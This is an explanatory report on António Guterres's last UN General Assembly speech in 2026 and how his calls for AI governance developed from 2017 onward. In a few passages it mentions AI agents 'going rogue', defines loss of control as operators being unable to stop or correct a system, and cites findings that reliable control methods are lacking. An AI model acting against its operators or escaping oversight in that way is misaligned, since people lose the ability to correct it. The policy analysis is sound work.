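# António Guterres's call for AI regulation in his final UN General Assembly address, September 2026

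## What can a UN Secretary-General do about AI?

António Guterres has headed the staff of the United Nations (UN) as its Secretary-General since January 2017, and his second five-year term ends on 31 December 2026. On 22 September 2026, he gave his last address at the opening of the General Assembly's general debate, a yearly series of speeches by national leaders, and asked governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) together. He had to ask because a Secretary-General cannot make rules for states. The AI bodies that the UN had set up by then advise, assess and discuss, but nothing they produce binds a state or a company.

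In the argument over such rules, "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and "loss of control" means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, applies the latter term only when an operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does, so a misbehaving system that someone can still switch off does not qualify.

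### The powers of the office

The Secretary-General is the UN's "chief administrative officer" under Chapter XV of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945. He reports to the General Assembly every year on the UN's work and carries out other functions that the main UN bodies give him. He may also bring to the Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for peace and security, any matter he thinks may threaten international peace. He has no vote in either body and cannot legislate. He may not take instructions from any government, and governments have agreed not to try to influence him.

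The strongest power on that list is the power to bring a matter to the Security Council under Article 99. Sievers and Daws (2026), in *As Secretary-General candidates are encouraged to act under Article 99*, point out that the Council's own rules then oblige its president to call a meeting. In July 1960 Dag Hammarskjöld, then Secretary-General, wrote to the Council about the crisis in the Congo, and it met the same day. But the rules only require a meeting, and the Council may decide to take no action.

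Secretaries-General have used Article 99 sparingly. Counts range from four times to more than a hundred, depending on whether they include the many times a Secretary-General raised a matter without citing the article. Three of Guterres's predecessors, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, Kofi Annan and Ban Ki-moon, never formally invoked it. An informal warning is easier to ignore. When Kurt Waldheim wrote to the Security Council about Lebanon's civil war in 1976 without naming Article 99, the Council held no formal meeting on Lebanon for the rest of the year. The cases that Sievers and Daws list between 1950 and 1989 are mostly wars, along with a coup and a hostage crisis. The article's phrase "any matter" is broad enough to cover an AI system that endangered peace, but a Secretary-General who invoked it for that purpose would have little precedent.

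How the office changes hands matters too. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, which means that any one of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a candidate. A Secretary-General who hopes for a second term has reason to be careful with all five. Guterres, in his last autumn, had no reappointment to lose. He also had no known heir to hand his proposals to. By early December 2026 the Council had held ten secret straw polls without agreeing on a successor, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), and the Charter has no provision for what happens if it fails, as Massoud (2026) notes in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*

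### Resolutions, decisions and treaties

When a politician calls for "international rules" on AI, the phrase can cover three quite different instruments.

A General Assembly resolution is the easiest to get. Each of the 193 member states has one vote, and none has a veto. The Assembly has real authority over the UN's own affairs, where it approves the budget, divides the bill among members and creates new bodies. Beyond those affairs, the United Nations Charter lets it only discuss issues and "make recommendations". A resolution can therefore set up an expert panel on AI and tell UN staff to support it, but it cannot require the United States or China to test a model before a company releases it. Even states that voted for such a requirement would be free to disregard it. Still, a resolution passed by a large majority puts on record what most governments consider proper, which can be a starting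 point for firmer rules.

A Security Council decision is firmer because every UN member agreed, on joining, to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. If the Council determines that something threatens the peace, it can order measures that include cutting economic relations and communications. The Charter otherwise keeps the UN out of essentially domestic matters, and a government might well argue that licensing its own AI companies is one of them. But that limit doesn't apply to measures the Council orders to enforce the peace. On paper, the Council could therefore declare some AI danger a threat to peace and order every state to act against it.

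In practice, the voting rule limits what the Security Council can do about AI. A decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Both countries are permanent members. The Council can therefore bind them only if each votes in favor or abstains, and in that case they could probably have reached a deal without it.

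A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Governments negotiate and sign a text, then each ratifies it through its own constitutional process, as they did with the UN Charter. A treaty is well suited to the detailed content of an AI rule, such as definitions, thresholds, inspections and a procedure for disputes. But it takes time, and any country can stay out, including those whose companies build the models. A Secretary-General can call for a treaty and provide staff and a venue for the talks, but he cannot negotiate on behalf of states or make them sign.

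All of these instruments address governments. An international rule affects a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou only after the company's government turns it into national law and starts to enforce it.

### Why the September speech gets attention

The general debate is "not really" a debate, according to Global Issues' *What to expect at the United Nations general debate* (2024), a reprint of a UN explainer. Representatives of the member states each deliver a speech, and no discussion follows. States that want to answer a speech do so at the end of the day or in writing. The Secretary-General speaks first, followed by the President of the General Assembly, then Brazil by long custom, then the United States as host country.

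Formally, the speech presents the annual report on the organisation's work that the UN Charter requires of the Secretary-General. The UN schedule for September 2025 lists this report as the first item of the morning, just before the opening of the general debate. Apart from the special high-level meetings of the same week, the general debate is the only UN debate in which heads of state and government regularly take part. So once a year, an official without legislative power addresses the people who have it, before any of them has spoken.

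Nearly 130 leaders gathered in New York in September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN chief calls for AI curbs, end to wars* (2026), which carried the Reuters account of the speech. The leaders of China, India, Germany and South Africa stayed away, and the absence of China's president, Xi Jinping, mattered most for an appeal about frontier AI.

### The UN's AI bodies in September 2026

Guterres began by setting up an advisory group, which a Secretary-General can do on his own authority. He created the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its 39 members included technology executives, government officials and academics, from countries including the United States, Russia and Japan. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, was published in September 2024 and made seven recommendations, including an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments,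 a network to build AI skills in poorer countries and a global fund to help pay for them. The report did not recommend a new international agency with powers of inspection or enforcement, and left that for states to consider if the risks became more serious.

The advisory body's report was not binding, but governments acted on two of its points almost at once. Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the Scientific Panel directly to the body's recommendation. Other parts have moved more slowly. In July 2026 Guterres announced that more than 20 countries supported a network for building AI capacity, as Johnson reported in *From AI to 'killer robots'*. At that time he was still only planning to ask the Assembly for the fund, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026).

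The governments' first commitment came in the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted on 22 September 2024 at the UN's Summit of the Future. In the Compact, which the UN describes as a shared vision for an open, safe and inclusive digital future, states decided to create a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on governing it. The Compact is legally an annex to a General Assembly resolution, so it is a political promise, and a state that breaks it faces embarrassment at most. It also left difficult questions open, such as who would sit on the panel, who would choose them and what they would be allowed to say.

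The Assembly took another eleven months to settle those details. On 26 August 2025 it adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It did so without a vote, which usually means that no government objected strongly enough to force one.

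Under the resolution, the Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publish one summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may not tell governments what to do about the dangers it describes. The Assembly confined both the Panel and the Dialogue to civilian AI, which excludes autonomous weapons, one of Guterres's oldest concerns. It gave them no new money from the UN budget. UN staff must support them "within existing resources", and states, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions, provided these are public. The Panel has no power to demand information from an AI company or to examine a model.

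The resolution gave the Secretary-General a substantial role in choosing the members. He had to run an open call and propose 40 people, balanced by region and gender, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and every other country represented has one. The Panel then elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as its Co-Chairs.

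The consensus of August 2025 broke down over the appointments to the Panel. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of appointees, and the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the UN meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Russia and China voted in favour, as did US allies in Europe and Asia, Newsday reported. The vote did not change the Panel's legal powers, but it put on record that the country with the most AI computing power opposed the Panel in its current form.

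The Panel published its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Among other things, the Panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN or of any government, so a politician would be wrong to cite it as the UN's view.

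Guterres set up his advisory body in October 2023, and the panel it recommended, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, delivered its first findings 33 months later, which is fast by UN standards. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would have doubled about five to eight times in those 33 months.

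Governments met to discuss the findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year and is open to companies, researchers and campaigners as well as states. Its formal output is a summary by its two Co-Chairs, who in 2026 were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states at the same table. All 193 were invited, but not all attended. The United States sent working-level officials.

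Tanner and colleagues also report on the six months of consultations beforehand, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. A Secretary-General who wants states to agree on safety rules is therefore addressing governments that, on the whole, have a different first priority.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" from the Co-Chairs' summary: AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity as well as access; deep divides in computing power, data and skills persist; human rights, above all the protection of children, must count at every stage of an AI system's life; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. The summary contains no targets or deadlines, and no commitment that a state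 could be accused of breaking. The Co-Chairs wrote it, and states did not negotiate or vote on it.

The resolution requires slightly more of the second Dialogue, which will take place in New York in May 2027. Its Co-Chairs must hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when states may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The common understandings are the closest that either body's mandate comes to a negotiated text on AI rules, and they too would not be binding.

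## What did Guterres say on 22 September 2026?

Guterres used his last general-debate speech to discuss who was gaining power, who was losing it and what they were doing with it. He named AI as one of four "tests of power", alongside war, the climate and inequality. The quotations below come from news reports, not an official UN text, and no single report gives the whole speech. The reports also give the tests in different orders. ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026), which carried the main Associated Press report, lists war and peace first, then climate, AI and inequality. Mahmud (2026), in *Guterres Warns World Faces Four Defining Tests of Power*, puts inequality second and AI last. The Associated Press order is probably the one he used, since that report stays closer to his phrasing.

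### Three movements of power and two futures

The official theme of the debate was restoring trust, and Guterres described how much had been lost. He said that over the past decade, divisions between countries had deepened, armed forces had attacked civilians, aid workers had died and governments had broken international law. Mahmud quotes him as saying, "Cracks have become canyons."

His explanation was that power was moving in three directions at once. It was passing from a few states to many, towards a "multipolar" world, a shift he called irreversible. It was also passing from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals". Louis (2026), in *UN chief warns of humans handing power to machines*, takes this to mean mainly technology companies and entrepreneurs. Guterres said their reach extended to politics, the economy, the flow of information and civic life.

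Guterres also said that power was passing from people to machines. His two examples were AI agents "going rogue" and lethal autonomous weapons that had moved "from science fiction to military reality". An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, and a rogue one presumably acts against the wishes of whoever runs it. No report says that he named an incident. He had listed AI among the main changes in world politics well before the passage devoted to it.

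Guterres then described two forms a multipolar world could take. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly begins general debate* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, has the longest quotations. The first form was "fragmentation and transactionalism", in which markets split, institutions weaken, and governments treat each dealing as zero-sum. He said the world was already heading that way in many respects. The second was "networked multipolarity", in which many centres of influence depend on one another and accept a common framework of international law.

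Guterres also revived an older phrase of his, the "Great Fracture", for a world divided into two rival blocs with separate economic, technological and security systems. Reporters tend to confuse this with fragmentation, which means a world of many quarrelling powers. Xinhua quotes him as saying that a networked world "can help us avoid" both the Great Fracture and domination by a single power. Because the leading AI companies are divided between the United States and China, common AI rules would be hardest to agree on if the world split into two technological systems.

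Guterres argued that a networked world would need strong institutions with the UN at their centre, and that these would have to reflect countries' present weight rather than "the power arrangements of 80 years ago". He said governments already had "a binding foundation" in the UN Charter.

He also rebuked the strongest states, saying they should recognise "that their power isn't so super" because recent years had shown that military force alone could not secure peace, according to Associated Press' *UN leaders' meeting convenes with secretary-general calling for 'world built on interdependence'* (2026).

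### War and climate

Guterres called peace and security "the first great power test" of the century. He asked the leaders to use their week in New York to demand an end to the fighting in the Middle East, Ukraine, Sudan, Myanmar and elsewhere, and a return to talks. He said many supposed ceasefires had given civilians no lasting protection.

On Gaza, Guterres called for compliance with the orders of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. He warned that the growth of Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank could further damage the prospects for a two-state solution, meaning a Palestinian state beside Israel. The war had also spread to Middle East sea routes, with the Houthi movement gaining ground along the Red Sea coast and tension continuing in the Strait of Hormuz. Geo News reported that he called for "de-escalation and dialogue", aid deliveries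 and the full restoration of navigation rights there. On Ukraine, he condemned Russia's full-scale invasion as a violation of the UN Charter.

The harshest language that reporters quoted from the speech was about climate. Guterres said oil companies were treating the atmosphere like an "open sewer", which AFP's *UN chief says 'Big Oil' treats atmosphere as open sewer* calls a withering attack. He demanded that "polluters must pay". He also backed national plans to move away from fossil fuels, according to a campaigners' release, Common Dreams' *Guterres' final UN speech calls for "polluters to pay"* (2026). The campaigners had brought more than two million signatures to the Assembly for the same cause, and they took the speech as a sign that their cause had gone mainstream.

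Guterres linked climate change to his theme by calling it an imbalance of power between generations, with "one generation consuming the future of the next". He said the world was almost certain to pass 1.5 degrees Celsius of warming, the limit governments set eleven years earlier. He called the growth of clean energy over the past decade one of the most promising shifts in power of the time.

### The AI passage

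*UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Guterres said about AI. He opened by saying that territory, industry and finance used to determine the balance of power between countries, and that data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly do so now. He said this new power was in few hands and was "racing ahead of our ability to understand its full consequences".

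He recalled warning almost a decade earlier that AI could transform lives and also disrupt labour markets, security and whole societies. He then said, "The danger is not technology. The danger is technology without accountability." He also described the danger as capability without oversight and decision-making without transparency.

He added that the risks were becoming harder to ignore, including for the companies that develop AI. In ABC News's stronger paraphrase, AI's developers are "sounding the alarm". Neither report quotes him on this point, so it is hard to tell how far he went. Either way, he accused the oil industry of causing the damage but cited AI developers partly as witnesses to a risk.

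His requests followed, in roughly this order:

1. Governments, especially those with the greatest AI capabilities, should take more responsibility for the risks and create ways to talk, be open with one another and cooperate.
2. They should bring to AI the "clarity of purpose and sense of urgency" with which Cold War rivals managed nuclear weapons. Those rivals had set up arrangements to reduce misunderstandings, control escalation and prevent catastrophe.
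3. The countries leading in AI should share information on new safety risks, cooperate on testing and evaluation, and work towards common safeguards.
4. All countries should coordinate, because the effects of AI cross borders. He pointed to what the UN already had: the Global Digital Compact, the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel.
5. The next phase should "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI" and add safeguards against its risks.
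6. Governments should work towards a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with "credible and independent oversight".
7. They should narrow the digital divide, so that developing countries share in the benefits.
8. They should protect children, who "must never become the test subjects for unregulated systems".
9. They should resolve never to surrender life-and-death decisions to machines. "Killer robots must have no place in our future," he said.

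The Scientific Panel had published a thematic brief on AI safety and loss of control shortly before the debate.

Guterres does not use the verb "regulate" in any of these quotations. It comes from the opening sentence of the Reuters report in Geo News, and his closest wording is the line about children and "unregulated systems". The word is still fair shorthand, since common safeguards and independent oversight would amount to regulation if governments adopted them. Mahmud writes that Guterres called for "binding" international cooperation on AI, but this is a paraphrase that nobody else's quotations support. In the quotations reporters give, he calls only the UN Charter binding. His quoted verbs on AI are mostly gentler, such as "cooperate", "advance" and "work towards".

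### Did he call AI an existential threat?

He used the word "existential" in the AI passage, but no reporter quotes him as saying that AI is an existential threat.

The longer phrase comes from the first sentence of the Associated Press report, which describes Guterres urging leaders to tackle "the existential threats" from the climate crisis, runaway AI and growing inequality. Those are the reporter's words, not a quotation from Guterres. The reporter also uses "existential" loosely. Strictly, an existential threat endangers humanity's survival or its long-term future, and few people would claim that of inequality.

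Further down, the same ABC News report says that Guterres urged AI rivals to come together, as Cold War rivals had, "to manage shared existential risks". In the reported words, this is the closest he came to calling AI an existential risk, but the fragment is ambiguous. He may have meant that AI now poses existential risks that rivals share. Or he may have been describing what the United States and the Soviet Union once did about nuclear weapons, before adding that AI demands the same urgency. Moyo's account fits the second reading a little better, because in it the nuclear comparison comes first and Guterres turns to AI with the word "today". On either reading, he put AI in the same class as nuclear weapons.

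Guterres had used the label before. In 2023 he told the same meeting that the world faced "a host of existential threats", from the climate crisis to "disruptive technologies", according to the UN's published text, so reporters who attached the phrase to his 2026 speech were describing a position he had already taken. But writers quoting the 2026 speech should use "shared existential risks" and mention the nuclear comparison.

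### Did he ask for a treaty on autonomous weapons?

Guterres apparently did not call for a treaty, a negotiation or a deadline. The reports contain the resolve about life-and-death decisions and the sentence about killer robots, but mention none of these.

Moyo, whose headline was about killer robots, reports no demand for a new treaty. This is good evidence that Guterres made none, because reporters look for such concrete requests in a speech like this one. It is weaker evidence than a full text would be, since news reports leave things out.

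Guterres had been more explicit before. UN News' *'Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant'* (2025) reported that at an informal UN meeting in May 2025, he called for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons and said there was "no place" for them in the world. In a July 2026 speech about AI governance in Geneva, he said they should be "banned by international law", according to OODA Loop's *'Killer Robots' Must Be Banned, U.N. Secretary-General Says*. The September sentence is very close to the 2025 one, which came with a call for a ban, so it seems more like a short form of his standing demand than a retreat from it. Still, the leaders in the hall could applaud the principle without agreeing to negotiate anything.

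### Inequality and UN reform

Guterres treated inequality as a question of who controls resources and opportunities. "Never has humanity possessed so much wealth, knowledge and technological capability," he said, yet billions of people still lacked enough food, clean water, schooling, health care or decent work. Governments, he said, would miss most of the development goals they had set for 2030. He linked inequality to climate change, since many poor countries suffer badly from warming they did little to cause.

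He asked for faster debt relief for developing countries and for stronger multilateral development banks, which lend for projects such as roads and power grids. He also wanted fairer access to Special Drawing Rights, a reserve asset that the International Monetary Fund issues to its members. The Fund allocates it roughly by the size of each member's economy, so most of it goes to the countries that need it least.

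Mahmud reports that Guterres announced the UN had, for the first time, reached full gender parity across its senior leadership, headquarters staff and professional posts. "Equality is not a dream; it is a decision," Guterres said. He could largely make that decision himself, while nearly everything else in the speech depended on governments.

Guterres also called for reform of the UN itself. He said the world's means of acting together were "under growing strain". The strain was partly financial, as the United States had cut its funding to the UN and left several of its agencies. He said the world's institutions still reflected the interests of "a largely bygone age", and he called the lack of a permanent African seat on the Security Council "unjust and indefensible". He urged leaders to commit to a wide-ranging package of reforms that member states had already adopted.

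### In the hall

Geo News reported that delegates applauded at length when Guterres defended the two-state solution, demanded that polluters pay, and pressed for reform of international institutions. He had championed all three causes throughout his ten years in office. The report mentions no applause for the AI passage. Delegates did not necessarily dislike it, but they responded more strongly to the other three causes.

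Press coverage was just as uneven. The Reuters report put AI first in its headline and opening sentence. AFP gave a whole story to the oil companies, and Common Dreams' *Guterres Hailed for Fiery Outgoing Speech Demanding Polluters Pay for Climate Crisis* (2026) also led with the climate. Xinhua's report on the opening quoted Guterres at length on multipolarity and the Charter and did not mention AI.

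Guterres asked the leading AI countries to share information on safety risks. The two that mattered most, the US and China, already had a similar proposal before them outside the UN. Two days before the speech, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that Washington had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Few of the leaders in New York that week could do much about frontier AI. Xi Jinping could, but he had stayed away and was due to meet the US president, Donald Trump, at a summit the same week.

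By the day of the speech, the Security Council had held three straw polls on the eight contenders to succeed Guterres, but no clear favourite had emerged.

Guterres ended by saying farewell to leaders he had worked with for up to ten years. He said that wherever he was after 1 January, he would keep championing the conviction that peace is possible and that "the power of law must prevail over the law of power". Louis reported that his voice rose as he promised to "never, ever give up" on the values of the UN Charter, and that the hall gave him a standing ovation.

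## How did Guterres's position on AI develop from 2017 to 2026?

Guterres correctly told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he had warned about AI almost a decade earlier. He had raised it in his first general-debate address, nine years and three days before, but gave it only two sentences. He added most of what he asked for in 2026 after that first address.

### The warning of 2017

On 19 September 2017, Guterres listed seven "threats and tests" facing the world, beginning with nuclear weapons and terrorism. The sixth was "the dark side of innovation". In the English text, *We are a World in Pieces* (2017), he called AI "a game changer that can boost development and transform lives in spectacular fashion" and said it might have "a dramatic impact on labour markets" and on "global security and the very fabric of societies". The AI passage is 38 words long and comes between remarks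 on the dark web and genetic engineering.

His recollection in 2026, as Moyo reported it, named the same effects in the same order. Guterres gave the 2017 speech in three languages, and the UN's text as delivered, *Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly* (2017), has the AI passage in French. It describes a danger to "la société mondiale" (global society), where the English version has "global security". He had just been talking about cyberwar, so the difference hardly weakens his claim, but a writer who wants to show that he linked AI to security in 2017 has to quote the English version.

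Guterres had also spoken about AI three months before the address, in *The Secretary-General's video message to the Artificial Intelligence for Global Good Summit* (2017). He mentioned his background in engineering and said AI was already changing the world "socially, economically and politically". He later took some pride in having raised the subject early. By his own count, quoted in The Washington Times (2023), only two other leaders "even uttered the term" AI at the Assembly in 2017.

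In 2017, Guterres said that governments and international organisations were not prepared for new technologies, that traditional regulation did not apply, and that these technologies demanded "a new generation of strategic thinking, ethical reflection and regulation". He offered the UN as a forum where states, companies, academics and civil society could discuss the way forward, but he proposed no rule, new body or deadline. The word "regulation" does not appear in what reporters quote from the AI passage of his 2026 address.

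### Jobs, weapons and a divided world, 2018 to 2021

A year later Guterres cut his list from seven challenges to two: climate change and the new risks from advances in technology. Ynetnews' *UN chief warns of technology's 'serious dangers'* gives his English phrase for the two, "epochal challenges".

In *Address to the General Assembly* (2018), jobs were the first risk Guterres discussed. He said workers would need retraining "at previously unimaginable scales", and governments might have to consider stronger safety nets and eventually a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He also discussed cybercrime, which some reports put at $1.5 trillion a year, disinformation, and news feeds that echo their users' views. Most of this concerned digital technology in general. He did not repeat the basic income idea in his 2019 or 2025 addresses, and he gradually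 stopped putting jobs first.

The AI-specific danger Guterres raised in his 2018 speech was weapons. He said that weapons able to select and attack a target on their own could set off new arms races, and that the prospect of machines with the power to take human life was "morally repugnant". He welcomed ten possible guiding principles on such weapons, which a group of government experts had drawn up in Geneva the month before. He did not ask the Assembly for a ban, but elsewhere that year he said, in remarks published by the United Nations, that international law should ban machines with the power and discretion to kill.

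His other proposals in 2018 still mainly called for discussion. In July he had set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation as a platform for governments, companies and researchers, and he urged leaders to use the UN to draw attention to the subject. He described only climate change as a threat to survival, calling it "une menace directe pour notre existence" (a direct threat to our existence), and treated military AI as a threat to peace.

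Guterres's discussion of AI became geopolitical in 2019, during the trade war between the United States and China. He warned of a "Great Fracture", a new risk that "may not yet be large, but it is real", and he revived this warning in 2026. In *Address to the 74th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2019), he said that if the world split in two, each side would have its own currency, trade and financial rules, military strategy, and "internet and artificial intelligence capacities". He presented AI as one of several things that would be divided, rather than as the danger itself. His answer was "a multipolar world with strong multilateral institutions", which is very close to the "networked multipolarity" he recommended in 2026.

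Earlier in 2019, in *Secretary-General's message for Third Artificial Intelligence for Good Summit*, Guterres listed "less human agency and accountability" among AI's dangers, along with less privacy, wider inequality and fewer jobs. He did not develop the point about agency and accountability, which looks more significant now than it probably did then.

Over the next two years, Guterres mostly repeated these themes in darker terms. In January 2020 he described four "horsemen" that threatened the future. One was digital technology, under which he mentioned lost jobs, fake news and the spread of autonomous weapons, according to CADE's *UN Secretary-General addresses the 'dark side of the digital world'*. That September, during the COVID-19 pandemic, he told a nearly empty Assembly hall that the world was "moving in a very dangerous direction" towards a new Cold War, Rappler reported. He again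 listed separate AI capacities among the signs of a split.

By 2021 he was describing the split as already under way. He feared the world was "creeping towards" two sets of economic and technological rules and "two divergent approaches in the development of artificial intelligence", according to United Nations in Jordan's *Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly*. He thought the result would be far less predictable than the Cold War.

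His language on weapons had changed in the same way. In 2018 he had spoken of autonomous weapons as a prospect, but in 2021 he said that they could "today choose targets and kill people without human interference", according to extracts from the speech collected by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. He now told the Assembly itself that they should be banned, and admitted that there was no consensus on how to regulate them. The Washington Times (2021) reported that he was also certain that any future major confrontation would begin with a massive cyberattack, and that he asked, "Where are the legal frameworks to address this?" So by 2021 Guterres was asking for law as well as discussion, but only for the military uses of AI.

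### An agency for AI, 2023

The biggest change came in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months some of the people who built such systems were publicly warning about them. "Even tech leaders and experts are warning of the potential dangers of AI," Guterres said in a July message to a UN summit in Geneva, *Urging Creation of Guardrails, Secretary-General Tells AI for Good Summit*. But he then listed dangers he had raised before, autonomous weapons and disinformation. He called for urgent agreement on "essential guardrails" for developing and using AI, Common Dreams reported.

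He went further on 18 July 2023, when the Security Council held its first meeting on AI. He told the Council that the creators of generative AI, which produces text, images and video, had themselves warned of catastrophic and even existential risks. He wanted states to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. And he welcomed calls for a new UN body to help govern AI, for which he offered three models:

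- the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons;
- the International Civil Aviation Organization, through which states agree on standards for air travel;
- the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research and cannot require anything of anyone.

These bodies have very different powers, so states that wanted inspectors and states that wanted only a scientific report could both support the proposal. It left open the difficult question of enforcement.

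At the General Assembly two months later, the atomic agency got most of the attention. The Washington Times reported that a key message of his address was that leaders should quickly consider creating a similar organisation to deal with both the benefits and the dangers of AI. The idea got no further. The advisory body he appointed that October published a report in 2024 that left the question of an agency for later. In 2025 governments created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, an arrangement similar to the climate panel, which was the least powerful of his three models.

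Guterres seems to have dropped his call for the agency without announcing it. He did not mention it in his 2025 address or his January 2026 priorities speech, and it does not appear in news reports of his speeches in Geneva, Shanghai and New York later in 2026. His reasons were probably practical. By then he had two new UN bodies to defend, and the United States had voted against staffing one of them. Calling for inspectors again would have made both bodies look inadequate.

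### From an agency to guardrails, 2024 and 2025

Guterres gave his 2024 address two days after governments had adopted the Global Digital Compact. As in 2023, he described the rapid rise of new technologies as an existential risk alongside the climate crisis, which he had not done in 2018. He complained that a handful of companies and individuals had gained enormous power over AI with little oversight. He also returned to his 2019 warning of a Great Fracture. In that warning, rival AI systems were one feature of a world that split for other reasons, but he now said that AI itself could split the world into two internets, two markets and two economies without a global approach to managing it.

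That December, he added environmental concerns in another address to the Security Council. He cited the resources that data centres consume and the competition between countries for the minerals that AI hardware needs, according to Global Issues' *Humanity's fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (2024).

By September 2025, Guterres's list of concerns about AI had grown long. In *Secretary-General's address to the Opening of the General Debate*, he said AI was "rewriting human existence in real time" and advancing faster than regulation. He spoke of tools for "mass surveillance, mass social control, mass disruption, and even mass destruction", of risks in biotechnology, and of power concentrated in a few hands. He mainly asked for "universal guardrails and common standards".

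In that speech, Guterres said, "No system should be deployed without transparency, safety, and accountability." This is stricter than anything reporters quote from him in 2026. Taken literally, it would require every AI system to meet safety conditions before release. Guterres did not say who would check that systems met them. He pointed instead to the new Panel and Dialogue, and to his proposals for voluntary financing so that all countries could "design and develop AI – not just consume it".

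Guterres also limited his demands, saying of AI, "The question is not how to stop it, but how to steer it." A little later he added, "Technology will not wait for us."

The day after that address, South Korea, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened a debate on AI. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General warns humanity cannot rely on algorithms* summarises the four priorities Guterres presented there. The first was human control over military AI, including any decision about nuclear weapons. The second was international rules to keep AI within the law from design to deployment. Here he warned that AI could make prohibited weapons easier to acquire, which is a separate risk from machines choosing their own targets. The other two were protecting reliable information and helping countries without AI capacity of their own.

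He ended by citing precedents. Global Issues' *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (2025) quotes him as saying that from "nuclear arms control to aviation safety", states had met dangerous technologies "by agreeing to rules, building institutions, and insisting on human dignity". Two of the agencies he had held up as models in 2023 worked in nuclear power and aviation. He still used these fields to argue that cooperation was possible, but no longer to argue for a particular institution.

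### Owners and machines, 2026

In January 2026 Guterres treated AI mainly as a problem of who owned it. He was presenting his priorities for the year to the General Assembly for the last time, and he raised AI while discussing inequality. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the General Assembly* (2026) he said that the richest one percent held 43 percent of the world's financial assets, and that the 500 richest people had added $2.2 trillion to their fortunes in a year. He argued that institutions became corrupt when a few individuals could sway elections or dictate public debate. He gave AI as an example, calling it "too consequential to be controlled only by a few companies", and asked how to protect children from "the tyranny of the algorithm".

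Guterres asked for guardrails, accountability, shared standards and help for countries falling behind. He did not mention autonomous weapons or AI systems escaping human control. The closest he came was a line about ensuring that "humanity steers technology, not the other way around".

Six months later, at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, he was much more worried about the machines. He said on 6 July that AI systems were "no longer tools awaiting instruction" and were writing code, acting online and making choices "with less and less human oversight". L'Orient Today quotes him as saying that institutions built to govern machines that follow commands were "not ready for machines that decide". He was probably influenced by how common AI agents had become and by the Scientific Panel's findings on control, published five days earlier.

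However, a company that stops checking its AI's work may still be able to resume checking it, so less oversight does not necessarily mean loss of control. In Geneva, Guterres mostly described people giving up oversight by choice. But he thought there was little time to decide, and said that later generations might not be able to "set the terms" for living alongside machines.

His requests in Geneva were more specific than before. He wanted common methods for assessing and verifying AI risks. He proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would have to prove that systems open to children were safe, show zero tolerance for sexual abuse and connect a child in distress with a real person. He argued for the pledge by comparing AI with medicines and toys, which must pass tests before they reach a child. He also asked AI companies to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030.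 He said his greatest worry was still the military use of AI, above all autonomous weapons.

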